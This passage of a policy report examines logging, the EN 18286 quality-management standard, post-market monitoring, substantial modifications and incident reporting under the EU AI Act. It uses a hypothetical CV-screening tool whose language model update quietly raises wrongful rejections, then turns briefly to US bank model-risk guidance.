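| 1 | Application 5520, reject, recruiter confirmed | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Application 5521, reject, no recruiter action | 7c1e | b042 |
| 3 | Application 5522, interview, recruiter confirmed | b042 | 39fa |

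Suppose the employer later changes entry 2 to "recruiter confirmed" to pretend that a recruiter reviewed application 5521. The entry's fingerprint becomes, say, e91d. Entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, b042, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the mismatch. The employer could put e91d into entry 3 as well, but that would change entry 3's own fingerprint from 39fa.

An employer that controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint so that the chain looks perfect. The protection therefore depends on an outsider having a copy of the last fingerprint. If the software sends 39fa to an independent company that evening, the employer cannot later change any of the three entries without contradicting that copy.

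Even then, the chain proves only that the entries have not changed since the outsider received the fingerprint, not that they were accurate to begin with. If the tool's clock was an hour slow, the chain preserves the wrong time. If the tool never recorded an event, the chain has no gap to reveal the omission. A mismatch does not identify who changed an entry or restore the original text, and a damaged disk can also cause one.

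Article 12 does not require a hash chain. The ISO/IEC draft requires companies to identify the measures they need to protect the integrity of their logs, which leaves room for simpler options such as strict access controls.

### Decisions that take many steps

A single record works reasonably well when a tool reads one CV and gives one answer. But an AI agent chooses and carries out a series of steps, often by calling other software such as a search engine, database or email program, so one decision can produce dozens of events.

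Suppose the vendor adds an agent that checks forklift certificates. It finds a certificate listed on a CV and queries a training register, which does not respond. The agent tries again, fails, and passes "no certificate found" to the language model, which rejects the applicant with a confidence of 0.93. A log of final outputs would show the rejection and its confidence score, but not the ten-minute register outage that caused it.

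The vendor can avoid this by giving the whole decision one reference number and recording, for each step, which earlier step led to it. According to VDE, the information to log under the ISO/IEC draft includes failed operations, retries and fallbacks, and recording these would reveal the problem with the register. The draft requires links between entries only where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible, and a vendor could dispute whether each of these conditions is met.

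Small error rates also add up over long chains of steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and each independently works 99% of the time, all 20 will work only 82% of the time. Without a record of the steps, the vendor would see that nearly one decision in five had gone wrong but have little idea which steps had failed.

### Can a complete log still be inadequate evidence?

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that recording every action may not be enough to support a yes-or-no finding about a particular event, such as whether protected data left a company or whether a person could have intervened. Janssen argues that the record also needs two things an ordinary action log may lack: a connection between the events and legal categories, such as a label marking a file as protected data, and the relation between events on which the finding depends.

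Janssen's main example has two agents in one organisation. Agent A is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and agent B is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. One morning, A reads the documents and B sends a message, and the log correctly records both actions as permitted. The legal issue is whether B's message contained information from A's documents. Analysing the log cannot settle this, because it would look the same if B had taken everything from a newspaper. A hash chain would not help either, since nobody has altered the log.

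The sample record has the same problem. It shows that Recruiter 14 confirmed the rejection, but not whether that recruiter had the authority to overturn it. If the system had already sent the rejection email at 10:45, the confirmation at 10:58 was a formality. The vendor could fix this fairly easily by recording the recruiter's permissions and the time of the email.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion is close to true by definition. Janssen assumes a log without the crucial information, then shows that nobody can recover that information from it. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if the logs companies use already contain these categories and relations. To find out, Janssen has designed an experiment, which had not taken place as of July 2026. Three panels of experts would answer the same legal questions from an action log, from a log that also shows where information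 came from, and from a record with the legal categories added.

A more practical objection is that investigators seldom have to rely on one log. They can read B's message, compare it with the documents, interview staff and look up who had which permissions that morning. Courts also often decide on evidence that falls short of certainty. So Janssen has shown that a log can be inadequate on its own, but not that it is inadequate as legal evidence.

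The argument for logging is strongest where other evidence disappears quickly. An AI agent's explanation of where it got a sentence is unreliable, and a company may delete the message containing that sentence within months. Recording the source when the agent writes the sentence may be the only way to preserve it.

Janssen also argues that a bare log might satisfy Article 12 without showing that the human oversight required by Article 14 was possible, which seems right for the 10:45 email. The European draft standard would help a little, because it defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to verify from the logs that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The CV tool's logs would therefore have to record at least the type of job.

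Janssen excludes robustness and fairness because they are patterns across many decisions. Reliability is also such a pattern, so thousands of plain log entries are more useful than one perfectly labelled record for measuring how often the tool reverses itself.

### Keeping less and keeping it longer

Every improvement so far has added information about people, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. The added information can affect recruiters as well as applicants. For example, an employer could use the three-second confirmation to discipline recruiter 14.

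The AI Act does not settle the conflict between logging and privacy, because its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. ISO/IEC would have companies explain and justify any limits they place on logging for privacy reasons, so an authority could at least see what was missing and why.

Better design removes some of the conflict. The vendor can store the CV separately and put only its fingerprint in the log. Deleting the CV then leaves the hash chain intact, whereas deleting it from inside a log entry would break the chain. The vendor can also log a label such as "career break: yes", which lets it compare error rates without keeping anyone's employment history, although readers then have to trust that the software applied the label correctly. The records may still be personal data if someone can connect application 5520 to a name.

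What nobody can design away is that, once the CV is gone, an expert cannot judge whether the rejection was right.

This problem gets worse over time, because companies keep the technical file for ten years but may keep the logs for only six months. Privacy is a better reason for deleting the logs than storage costs, which are small. If each record takes up a kilobyte, a million applications a year produce one gigabyte of logs, and ten years' worth would fit on a cheap memory stick.

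Six months is also only the minimum, and the retention period must suit the system's purpose. Where harm is irreversible, CEN's draft would require companies to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace it to its cause. Missing out on a job may well count as irreversible, since the employer has usually hired someone else. Hiring discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of decisions, which can easily take more than six months.

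A sensible vendor might keep individual records for two years, preserve the relevant ones for longer when someone complains, and keep monthly totals for the rest of the ten years, broken down by version, outcome and how often recruiters disagreed. An inspector in 2035 could then see whether rejections jumped in the month the language model changed. But the inspector would have to trust the totals, because the fingerprint of a deleted log is useless unless someone has kept a copy of the log to compare with it.

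## Quality management and the European standards

Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests, changes and monitors its products. A vendor should include in these procedures how long it keeps its logs and who may delete them. They also set out how the vendor tests any version of the CV tool and who can approve its release, while the technical file records how version 3.2 scored.

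Article 17 lists thirteen elements of a quality management system, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its compilation of the amended Act. They include record-keeping, a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for testing, data management, incident reporting and a statement of what each manager is responsible for. A small provider may scale the system to its size if it keeps the rigour the Act requires. Banks can mostly rely on the internal governance rules they already follow under financial services law.

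The article requires test procedures but does not describe a good one. EU product law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, and the first of these for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management.

### From request to legal effect

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman's letter opening an inquiry into the process. Lawmakers did not adopt the AI Act until June 2024, so the drafters spent their first year working from a draft of the law.

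A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC then writes a draft with experts from the national standards bodies. The committee sends the draft to those bodies for a public enquiry, in which they gather comments and vote. It then revises the draft and normally puts it to a final vote, the step that AI standards may now skip. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), another draft in the series, explains on its cover page that once CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, every national body must make it a national standard unchanged.

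Adoption has no effect under the AI Act until the Commission reviews the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. The CV vendor would no longer have to argue that its way of approving tests is adequate in principle, and an inspector who thought otherwise would have to show why. The presumption lasts only while the reference stays in the Official Journal. Following the standard is voluntary, and a provider can try to prove compliance another way.

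According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 made it applicable on 14 October. Almost three years and five months passed between the request for the standard and its legal effect.

### Which duties EN 18286 covers

An annex to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went out for enquiry in October 2025, shows what the drafters meant it to cover.

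| Duty in the AI Act | Coverage claimed in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Article 17(1): the thirteen elements | Covered, but the risk management element only if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(2): scaling the system to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 11(1), first sentence: having a technical file before sale and keeping it up to date | Covered |
| Article 72: post-market monitoring | Covered |
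| Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15: risk, data, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Not listed |

The second row matters to a vendor with 20 staff, which may simplify its procedures but gets no protection from the standard if an authority decides that it simplified them too much.

The last row matters to everybody, because a company could follow EN 18286 perfectly and have no presumption that its product is accurate.

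The decision of October 2026 determines what the presumption of conformity covers, since the Commission can cite a standard in part or with restrictions. A later version of the standardisation request, which the European Commission wrote after the Act became law, describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, a range that excludes Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, describes the standard as giving companies "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity", especially with Article 17, which is a more cautious claim than a presumption. A provider that wants to rely on the standard in a dispute should check the wording of the decision first.

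### What the 2025 draft asks for

The enquiry draft is free to read, but companies have to buy the final standard, whose wording and clause numbers may differ from what follows. The draft's references to the standards on logging and accuracy, at least, went out of date in 2026, when CEN and CENELEC renumbered that series.

CEN-CENELEC's draft separates the documents that describe the company from those that describe one product. The company documents must be common to all the provider's AI systems, written for auditors, and available in an official EU language. Each document needs identifying details such as a title, date or author. Only the people who approved a document, or another designated group with the relevant background information, may approve a change to it. For example, if the CV vendor's head of testing has set a minimum accuracy of 88%, a sales director could not lower it to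 80% just before a launch without that approval.

The draft would require companies to keep documents about a system for at least the system's lifetime, which could be longer than the ten years the Act requires. But the company defines that lifetime, and it could read the clause's final words, "or as specified by applicable regulatory requirements", as permission to stop at ten years.

The rules on testing depend on a distinction between verification and validation. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation adds the condition that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. If a vendor required its hiring tool to agree with at least 88% of employers' past decisions and the tool agreed with 90%, it would pass verification but could still fail validation if its intended purpose is to find people who can do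 the job.

For both, the provider must write down its test methods and its "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable" measures for accepting a result. Verification tests must also be reproducible, so a second tester with the same CVs, prompt and model version should get about the same accuracy. The provider achieves this mainly by recording the conditions of each test. This is more than Annex IV of the Act requires in the technical file, and it is the draft's most useful provision for reliability.

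The draft doesn't specify how close "about the same" has to be, how many runs a tester needs, or what minimum score a tool must reach. A vendor could write down a minimum of 60%, test the tool, get 62% and have followed the procedure. An authority could object that 60% is too low for a hiring tool, but it would be relying on Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, rather than on the quality management standard.

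One of the draft's examples, also about hiring, calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about possible impacts before building a system to recruit or manage people. But the rule it illustrates says only that providers "should consider" consultation. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a vendor that did not consult any applicants could still conform.

### The justification a provider owes without a standard

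According to the draft, providers can meet each of the Act's requirements in four ways. They can use a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited, "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing, some other standard, or a technical solution of their own. The draft's example of the last option is a maker of AI fall detectors that relies on a method it developed in-house after an in-depth risk assessment.

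A provider that uses a cited standard or a common specification mainly has to record which requirements that standard or specification covers. If the provider uses either of the other options, or if a harmonised standard covers a requirement only partly, the technical file must identify each requirement that no harmonised standard or common specification fully covers, describe and justify the provider's own measures, and include objective evidence that the system meets the requirement.

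The vendor might justify its measures for the CV tool's accuracy by explaining why it used three recruiters to label 2,000 CVs and why rejecting up to 16% of suitable applicants is acceptable. The test report would be the objective evidence. A statement that the vendor followed "industry best practice" would be neither a justification nor objective evidence.

The draft requires the provider to keep supplied components "within the control" of its quality management system and to document this. Meeting this requirement is harder for the language model, because a small vendor has little control over a large model company. The vendor can treat each new release like a delivery of parts, run its acceptance tests before switching to it, and keep the results.

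### The other standards

EN 18286 is the only cited standard so far. CEN-CENELEC sent the risk management draft out for enquiry in May 2026, and its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), was on sale by July. Most of the other stages below come from Portail Qualité's July list, so some drafts may have advanced to a later stage since.

| Subject | Article | Standard | Latest known stage | Source |
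|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | In force since 14 October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Enquiry, May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| Data quality | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development | Portail Qualité |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development | Portail Qualité |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry, by June 2026 | Smith |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development | Portail Qualité |
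| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development | Portail Qualité |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Previously prEN 18229-2 | No part named in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft on sale, July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| Evaluating language systems | Supports 15 | ISO/IEC 23282 | In development | Portail Qualité |
| Evaluating computer vision | Supports 15 | prEN 18281 | In development | Portail Qualité |
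| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development | Portail Qualité |

Part numbers in older material may be out of date. In October 2025, prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part, and 18229-2 covered transparency. A 2025 compliance plan that lists "18229-2" as the source of its accuracy tests now cites the wrong document.

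Work on accuracy and robustness may be continuing despite their absence from the July list of major projects, since Portail Qualité names only 17 of the 35 European AI standards and related documents it counts as in development. But the logging part had reached enquiry by July, while the list did not include the parts that would explain how a company should measure whether its system works.

Even the faster standards will arrive late for companies. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027, as expected, and the Commission takes about three months to publish the reference, as it did with EN 18286, the reference will appear around the start of September. The CV vendor would then have three months to compare its logs with the standard and rebuild them before its duties begin in December.

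### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many companies already advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. An outside auditor checks how the company manages AI and issues a certificate. The certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited the standard.

The two standards also have different aims. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. According to its notes, this regulatory purpose is why its criteria for setting quality objectives differ from those in ISO/IEC 42001. ISO 9001, the general quality standard, differs even more because its idea of quality includes customers' expectations. The CV vendor's customers are employers, who might be satisfied with a tool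 that quickly rejects good applicants.

A comparison table in the draft lists no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the strategy for regulatory compliance or for the whole chapter on operation, which covers suppliers, changes, monitoring and serious incidents. The table slightly exaggerates the difference for that chapter, because the chapter copies its clause on recording failures to meet requirements word for word from ISO/IEC 42001.

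A certified vendor can therefore probably reuse its staff training, internal reviews and procedures for correcting mistakes. It would still have to add the legal strategy, acceptance limits for each system's tests, and the monitoring and reporting that the Act requires. To use ISO/IEC 42001 instead of EN 18286, it would have to show, element by element, that its procedures satisfied Article 17.

### Private committees and public law

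Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards are developed. It had already objected, in a question to the Commission, that CEN and CENELEC publish neither minutes nor a list of participants and bind participants to confidentiality. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed to the World Trade Organization's principles for standards and to a mandatory code of conduct, which participants are reminded of at the start of each meeting, but these do not give the public the record that minutes would.

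*Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an unsigned article, reports that 23 representatives (16%) in the group's sample came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society, which implies a sample of about 144 people. The count comes from an advocacy group and is hard to check without an official list. The article adds that the groups representing societal interests have no vote.

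A large share of company experts doesn't prove that companies weakened the rules. The phrase "or other suitable measures", which lets a provider avoid numerical test limits, could be a concession to industry or could equally reflect the need for one standard to cover both CV tools and fall detectors. Minutes would show who proposed the phrase and why.

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

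The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to use its influence to open up the process and made a series of suggestions, which the Commission does not have to follow. The office publicised the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

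Price is another barrier. A rejected applicant who wants to know what the CV vendor should have done can read the AI Act for free but has to pay for EN 18286. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to release some harmonised standards to two non-profit groups, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing them (Euronews, 2024). The ruling concerned access to documents the Commission held and did not require standards bodies to put their whole catalogue online.

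CEN and CENELEC argue that harmonised standards create legal certainty and turn regulation into usable engineering practice. The 2025 draft supports the second claim. Article 17 requires "test and validation procedures", and the draft translates these into acceptance limits and reproducible tests that an engineer can apply and an inspector can check. Without a common text, each vendor would have to devise its own limits and tests, and authorities in 27 countries might judge the same procedure differently. But CEN-CENELEC's claim that EN 18286 "changes everything" is hard to accept while the accuracy standard is missing.

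The critics have a stronger case about secrecy than about influence, and secrecy is easier to fix. Giving civil society groups a vote might slow down a process that is already late, but publishing the minutes and the names of participants should take very little time.

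## Monitoring, changes and incidents after release

A signed test report from September 2027 is good evidence about the CV-screening tool at that time. By the following spring, employers may be using the tool for other kinds of job, and the language model's supplier may have replaced the model. The AI Act relies on a monitoring plan, a record of changes and reports of serious incidents to keep the technical file accurate. EN 18286 covers how a provider should organise these, although the details below come from its 2025 draft.

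### The monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, so the provider cannot just wait for complaints. Osborne Clarke's compilation shows that the data may come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider judge whether the system still complies with the Act. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, and police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

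Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives a hospital example. One company's system estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and another company's system uses that estimate to decide when to sound an alarm on the ward. If the first company recalibrates its estimates, the alarms may become less accurate even though the alarm system itself has not changed, and a provider that monitored only its own product would miss this.

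The article does not list the data to collect or set a frequency. For the CV tool, a reasonable plan might look like this, with invented limits:

| What the vendor collects | Source | How often | When the vendor investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants rejected | The tool's logs | Weekly | The share moves by more than 5 percentage points |
| Rejections that recruiters overturn | Employers | Monthly | Recruiters overturn more than 3% |
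| Results on the 2,000 test CVs | The vendor's own rerun | Weekly | The tool misses any threshold in the technical file |
| Expert judgements on a sample of rejected CVs | Recruiters paid by the vendor | Every three months | Wrong rejections are more common than in the original test |
| Complaints | Applicants and employers | As they arrive | Someone credibly alleges discrimination |

The expert judgements are the most expensive item and probably the hardest to do without. An employer soon notices if the tool sends it unsuitable people to interview, but it never meets the suitable people the tool rejected, so customer feedback would miss those errors. The weekly rerun is cheaper because the recruiters have already labelled those CVs, but the vendor can only do it if data protection law lets it keep them, and it will not detect differences between this year's applicants and last year's.

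CEN-CENELEC's draft would require the provider to define in advance what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. A breach could be a single event, a group of events over a set period or a gradual shift in performance. Without such a definition, a provider could collect data every week and never have to act on it. The last column of the table gives these definitions for the CV tool.

The vendor also depends on employers for some of the data. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and to inform the provider where relevant, which is much less than a monthly report. The draft standard requires a provider that cannot monitor a system directly to include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use if they are needed to reduce risk. A careful vendor would also put them in the sales contract.

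The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the vendor's duties begin. The plan is part of the technical file, which must exist before the first sale, so a vendor that waits for the template will have little time to arrange to get data from its customers.

### When an update needs a new assessment

An unplanned update is a substantial modification if it changes the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. The system then needs a new conformity assessment.

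The vendor, which does its own assessment of the CV tool, may not have to repeat all of it after a change. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr applies to AI, lets a company reuse tests and documents on aspects that a modification does not affect. This would save little work when the vendor replaces the language model, because almost every result in the file depends on the model.

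Schnurr also gives the example of a retailer that buys software assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to be substantial, in which case the retailer would become the provider and take on the vendor's duties.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score an applicant needs for the shortlist. Lowering the score involves no new code or data, but it could change the outcome for more applicants than a software update would.

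Much depends on how "affected" is interpreted. If a new language model raises the CV tool's accuracy from 90% to 93%, its performance has changed, but the tool presumably still complies. If accuracy drops to 80%, below the vendor's own threshold of 88%, the vendor would struggle to argue that compliance was unaffected. Between those cases, the vendor has to use its judgement and should record its reasons at the time. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on where to draw the line. The guidelines will also matter to vendors relying on the exception for older systems, because the Act's preamble treats a "significant" design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

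Schnurr argues that routine updates should normally stay outside these rules, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. This position would suit companies that update their products often, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input. But the argument is reasonable. The paper also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one, a safeguard that companies may like less.

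Suppose the CV tool starts at 90% accuracy and each of five updates lowers it by one percentage point. A vendor that tolerates a one-point loss and compares each version only with the previous one will approve all five, leaving accuracy at 85%. If it instead compares each version with the one it originally assessed, it will reject the second update, which would lower accuracy to 88%.

### Changes planned in advance

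The Act expressly lets systems that continue to learn after release change without a new assessment, as long as the provider specified the changes in its initial assessment and described them in the technical file. The definition of substantial modification has a similar effect for other systems.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed version of this idea. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into three parts, and the 2025 draft of EN 18286 has a close counterpart to each.

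| Part of the FDA plan | What it contains | Counterpart in the draft of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | The changes, their expected effect on performance, and how to identify each version |
| Modification protocol | The data, tests and acceptance criteria for each change, and how the manufacturer will release it | A step-by-step procedure with data, test methods, acceptance limits and the update process |
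| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | The risks, how testing has reduced them, and the combined effect of all the changes |

In an early official example, from a 2019 FDA discussion paper, software monitors the heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies, and its plan specifies how it will collect data and test the new version. An update that achieves this needs no new FDA review. If the manufacturer also wants to claim that the software can predict instability, it has to apply again, because the plan did not cover that use.

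A similar entry for the CV tool could let the vendor switch to a newer release of the same language model if the tool still meets every threshold on the 2,000 test CVs and at most 4% of applicants get different answers across five runs. The entry would also specify who approves the switch and how long the old release must stay available.

The main difference is that FDA reviewers examine a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the CV vendor approves its own. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define their initial assessment. A vendor could write that it "may replace the language model with any newer version" and later argue that it had foreseen every replacement. An authority should be reluctant to accept that argument, since a plan without acceptance limits gives no reason to think that the changed tool will comply.

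CEN-CENELEC's draft standard is weaker than the EU AI Act on documenting planned changes. The draft states that the technical documentation "can include" the description, the test limits and the impact assessment. In a standard, "can" expresses a possibility, so a provider could leave out the test limits without contradicting this clause. Annex IV of the Act requires the documentation to describe planned changes and the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

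### What counts as a serious incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they occurred. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

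A breach of fundamental rights is the only kind of reportable incident likely to apply to a CV tool. Wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant does not in itself breach anyone's rights, so the tool could become much less accurate without causing a reportable incident, as long as its errors did not amount to unlawful discrimination or some other breach. A lack of incident reports therefore does not show that a provider's system is reliable.

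Under the Commission's draft guidance, violations of fundamental rights would be reportable only if they were serious and affected many people, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). But an indirect causal link between the AI system and the violation would be enough, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. A vendor therefore could not avoid reporting discriminatory selection just because a recruiter had confirmed the system's choice.

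The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A discriminatory hiring tool sold across Europe could count as one. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 mentions the two-day limit only for critical infrastructure, so a vendor that copied its deadlines from the draft could report a widespread infringement too late.

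Two days is very little time to find a cause, but the first report is allowed to be incomplete. Employers must also pass on what they know quickly. According to Freshfields, the draft guidance would make an employer take over the reporting duties if it cannot get an answer from the vendor within 24 hours. Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 73 does not specify which evidence to save. For the CV tool, the vendor should at least copy the relevant logs, prompt, settings and outputs, and ask the model company to keep the release in question available, although the article gives the vendor no power to require this.

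Under the July amendment, a company that develops both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it generally reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The CV vendor uses another company's model, so it would still report to a national authority.

The Act required guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft and a reporting template, on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and the Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. DLA Piper (2025) noted that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined and that industry had criticised the resulting confusion.

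The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably starts for the CV vendor on the postponed date of December 2027, although the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026.

### The language model changes and the tool gets worse

Suppose the model company releases a new version of its language model on 11 February 2028. The vendor's software always requests "the latest model", so the CV tool starts using the new version that day, even though nobody at the vendor has changed anything.

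If the vendor ran its 2,000 test CVs on the new model, it would get these results:

| Measure | September 2027 | After the update | Vendor's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 89.3% | At least 88% |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 90 of 600 (15%) | 144 of 600 (24%) | At most 16% |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 110 of 1,400 (8%) | 70 of 1,400 (5%) | None set |
| Accuracy for people with career breaks | 82% | 74% | At least 80% |

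The tool has become stricter. It wrongly rejects many more suitable people, but it also selects fewer unsuitable ones, so its overall accuracy hardly changes. Employers might be pleased, because their interviews are going better.

The change record should be the first safeguard against this problem. If the vendor had requested a named release and tested the new one before switching, it would have seen two missed thresholds and kept the old model, and no applicant would have been harmed. The safeguard fails here because the vendor's procedure starts only when its own staff change something. It would also fail if the vendor tested the new release but checked only overall accuracy.

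The vendor's written agreement with the model company could have prompted the test. Article 25(4) requires that agreement but, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amended text, does not expressly mention advance notice of new versions. Schnurr finds that the Act largely does not address how companies in the supply chain should tell each other about modifications, so the vendor needs to negotiate a notice period and continued access to the old release.

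Monitoring is the next chance to catch the problem, and the weekly rerun of the test CVs would reveal it within about seven days. The logs alone might not, because the share of applicants rejected in the test rises from 69% to 73.7%, and this increase of 4.7 percentage points is just inside the plan's limit of 5. Recruiters' corrections would not help much either if recruiters confirm rejections in three seconds, as Recruiter 14 does.

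If the plan had no weekly rerun, the vendor might not find out until its experts judged a sample of rejected CVs at the end of March, seven weeks after the update. By then, the tool would have wrongly rejected about 1,260 more people than the old model would have, based on 2,000 suitable applicants a week across all the vendor's customers.

The vendor would file an incident report last, if at all. Women may be more likely than men to have career breaks, so the model's lower accuracy for applicants with career breaks could amount to indirect sex discrimination. The vendor would need figures by sex to investigate this, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to know that the model changed. Once the vendor suspects discrimination on this scale, it should send a short initial report before switching back to the old model, so that it can stop the harm quickly without appearing to have interfered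 with the evidence.

The vendor also has to decide whether the update was a substantial modification. It probably was, because it was unplanned and pushed the tool past two of the vendor's own limits. But under the Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider, so a literal reading could make the model company responsible for a hiring tool it has never seen. Lawmakers probably did not intend that. The AI Office's guidelines should settle the point, because a vendor that can blame its supplier for the change has less reason to look for it.

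## US federal rules for banks, medical devices and agencies

No US federal law requires the vendor of the CV-screening tool to write a technical file or to tell a regulator when the tool's language model changes. But bank regulators examine the models that banks use, the FDA reviews AI-enabled medical devices before sale, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets conditions for federal agencies' use of AI.

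### How banks should check their models

Banks use models for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default on a loan. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance on managing such models. The Federal Reserve issued this replacement as SR 26-2, superseding SR 11-7, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

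The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, including how reliable it is. The bank assesses and documents the model's design, including its assumptions, data and the developers' tests. It also compares the model's outputs with what happened, a check the regulators call outcomes analysis. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether changes in customers, products or markets have made it less accurate.

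Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default within a year, but 300 do. If defaults were independent of each other, chance alone would rarely push the total above about 230. The bank would have to find out whether the model is faulty or a recession has hit many borrowers at once.

Outcomes analysis is strong evidence because it compares predictions with what borrowers did, whereas the CV tool is judged against a panel's opinion. But like employers' feedback on that tool, it leaves out the people who were rejected, so the bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

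Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need prevents this, the regulators advise them to limit the model's use or watch it more closely. The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. These experts may work for the bank, but even internal challenge is more than the EU AI Act expressly requires of a vendor assessing its own CV tool.

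The same principles apply to models a bank buys. Even if a vendor refuses to share its code, data or method, the bank should understand the model's design, monitor its results and document any adjustments the bank makes. Outcomes analysis is especially useful for these models because a bank with its own repayment records can check the vendor's predictions against them without seeing inside the model.

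### Less detail than in 2011

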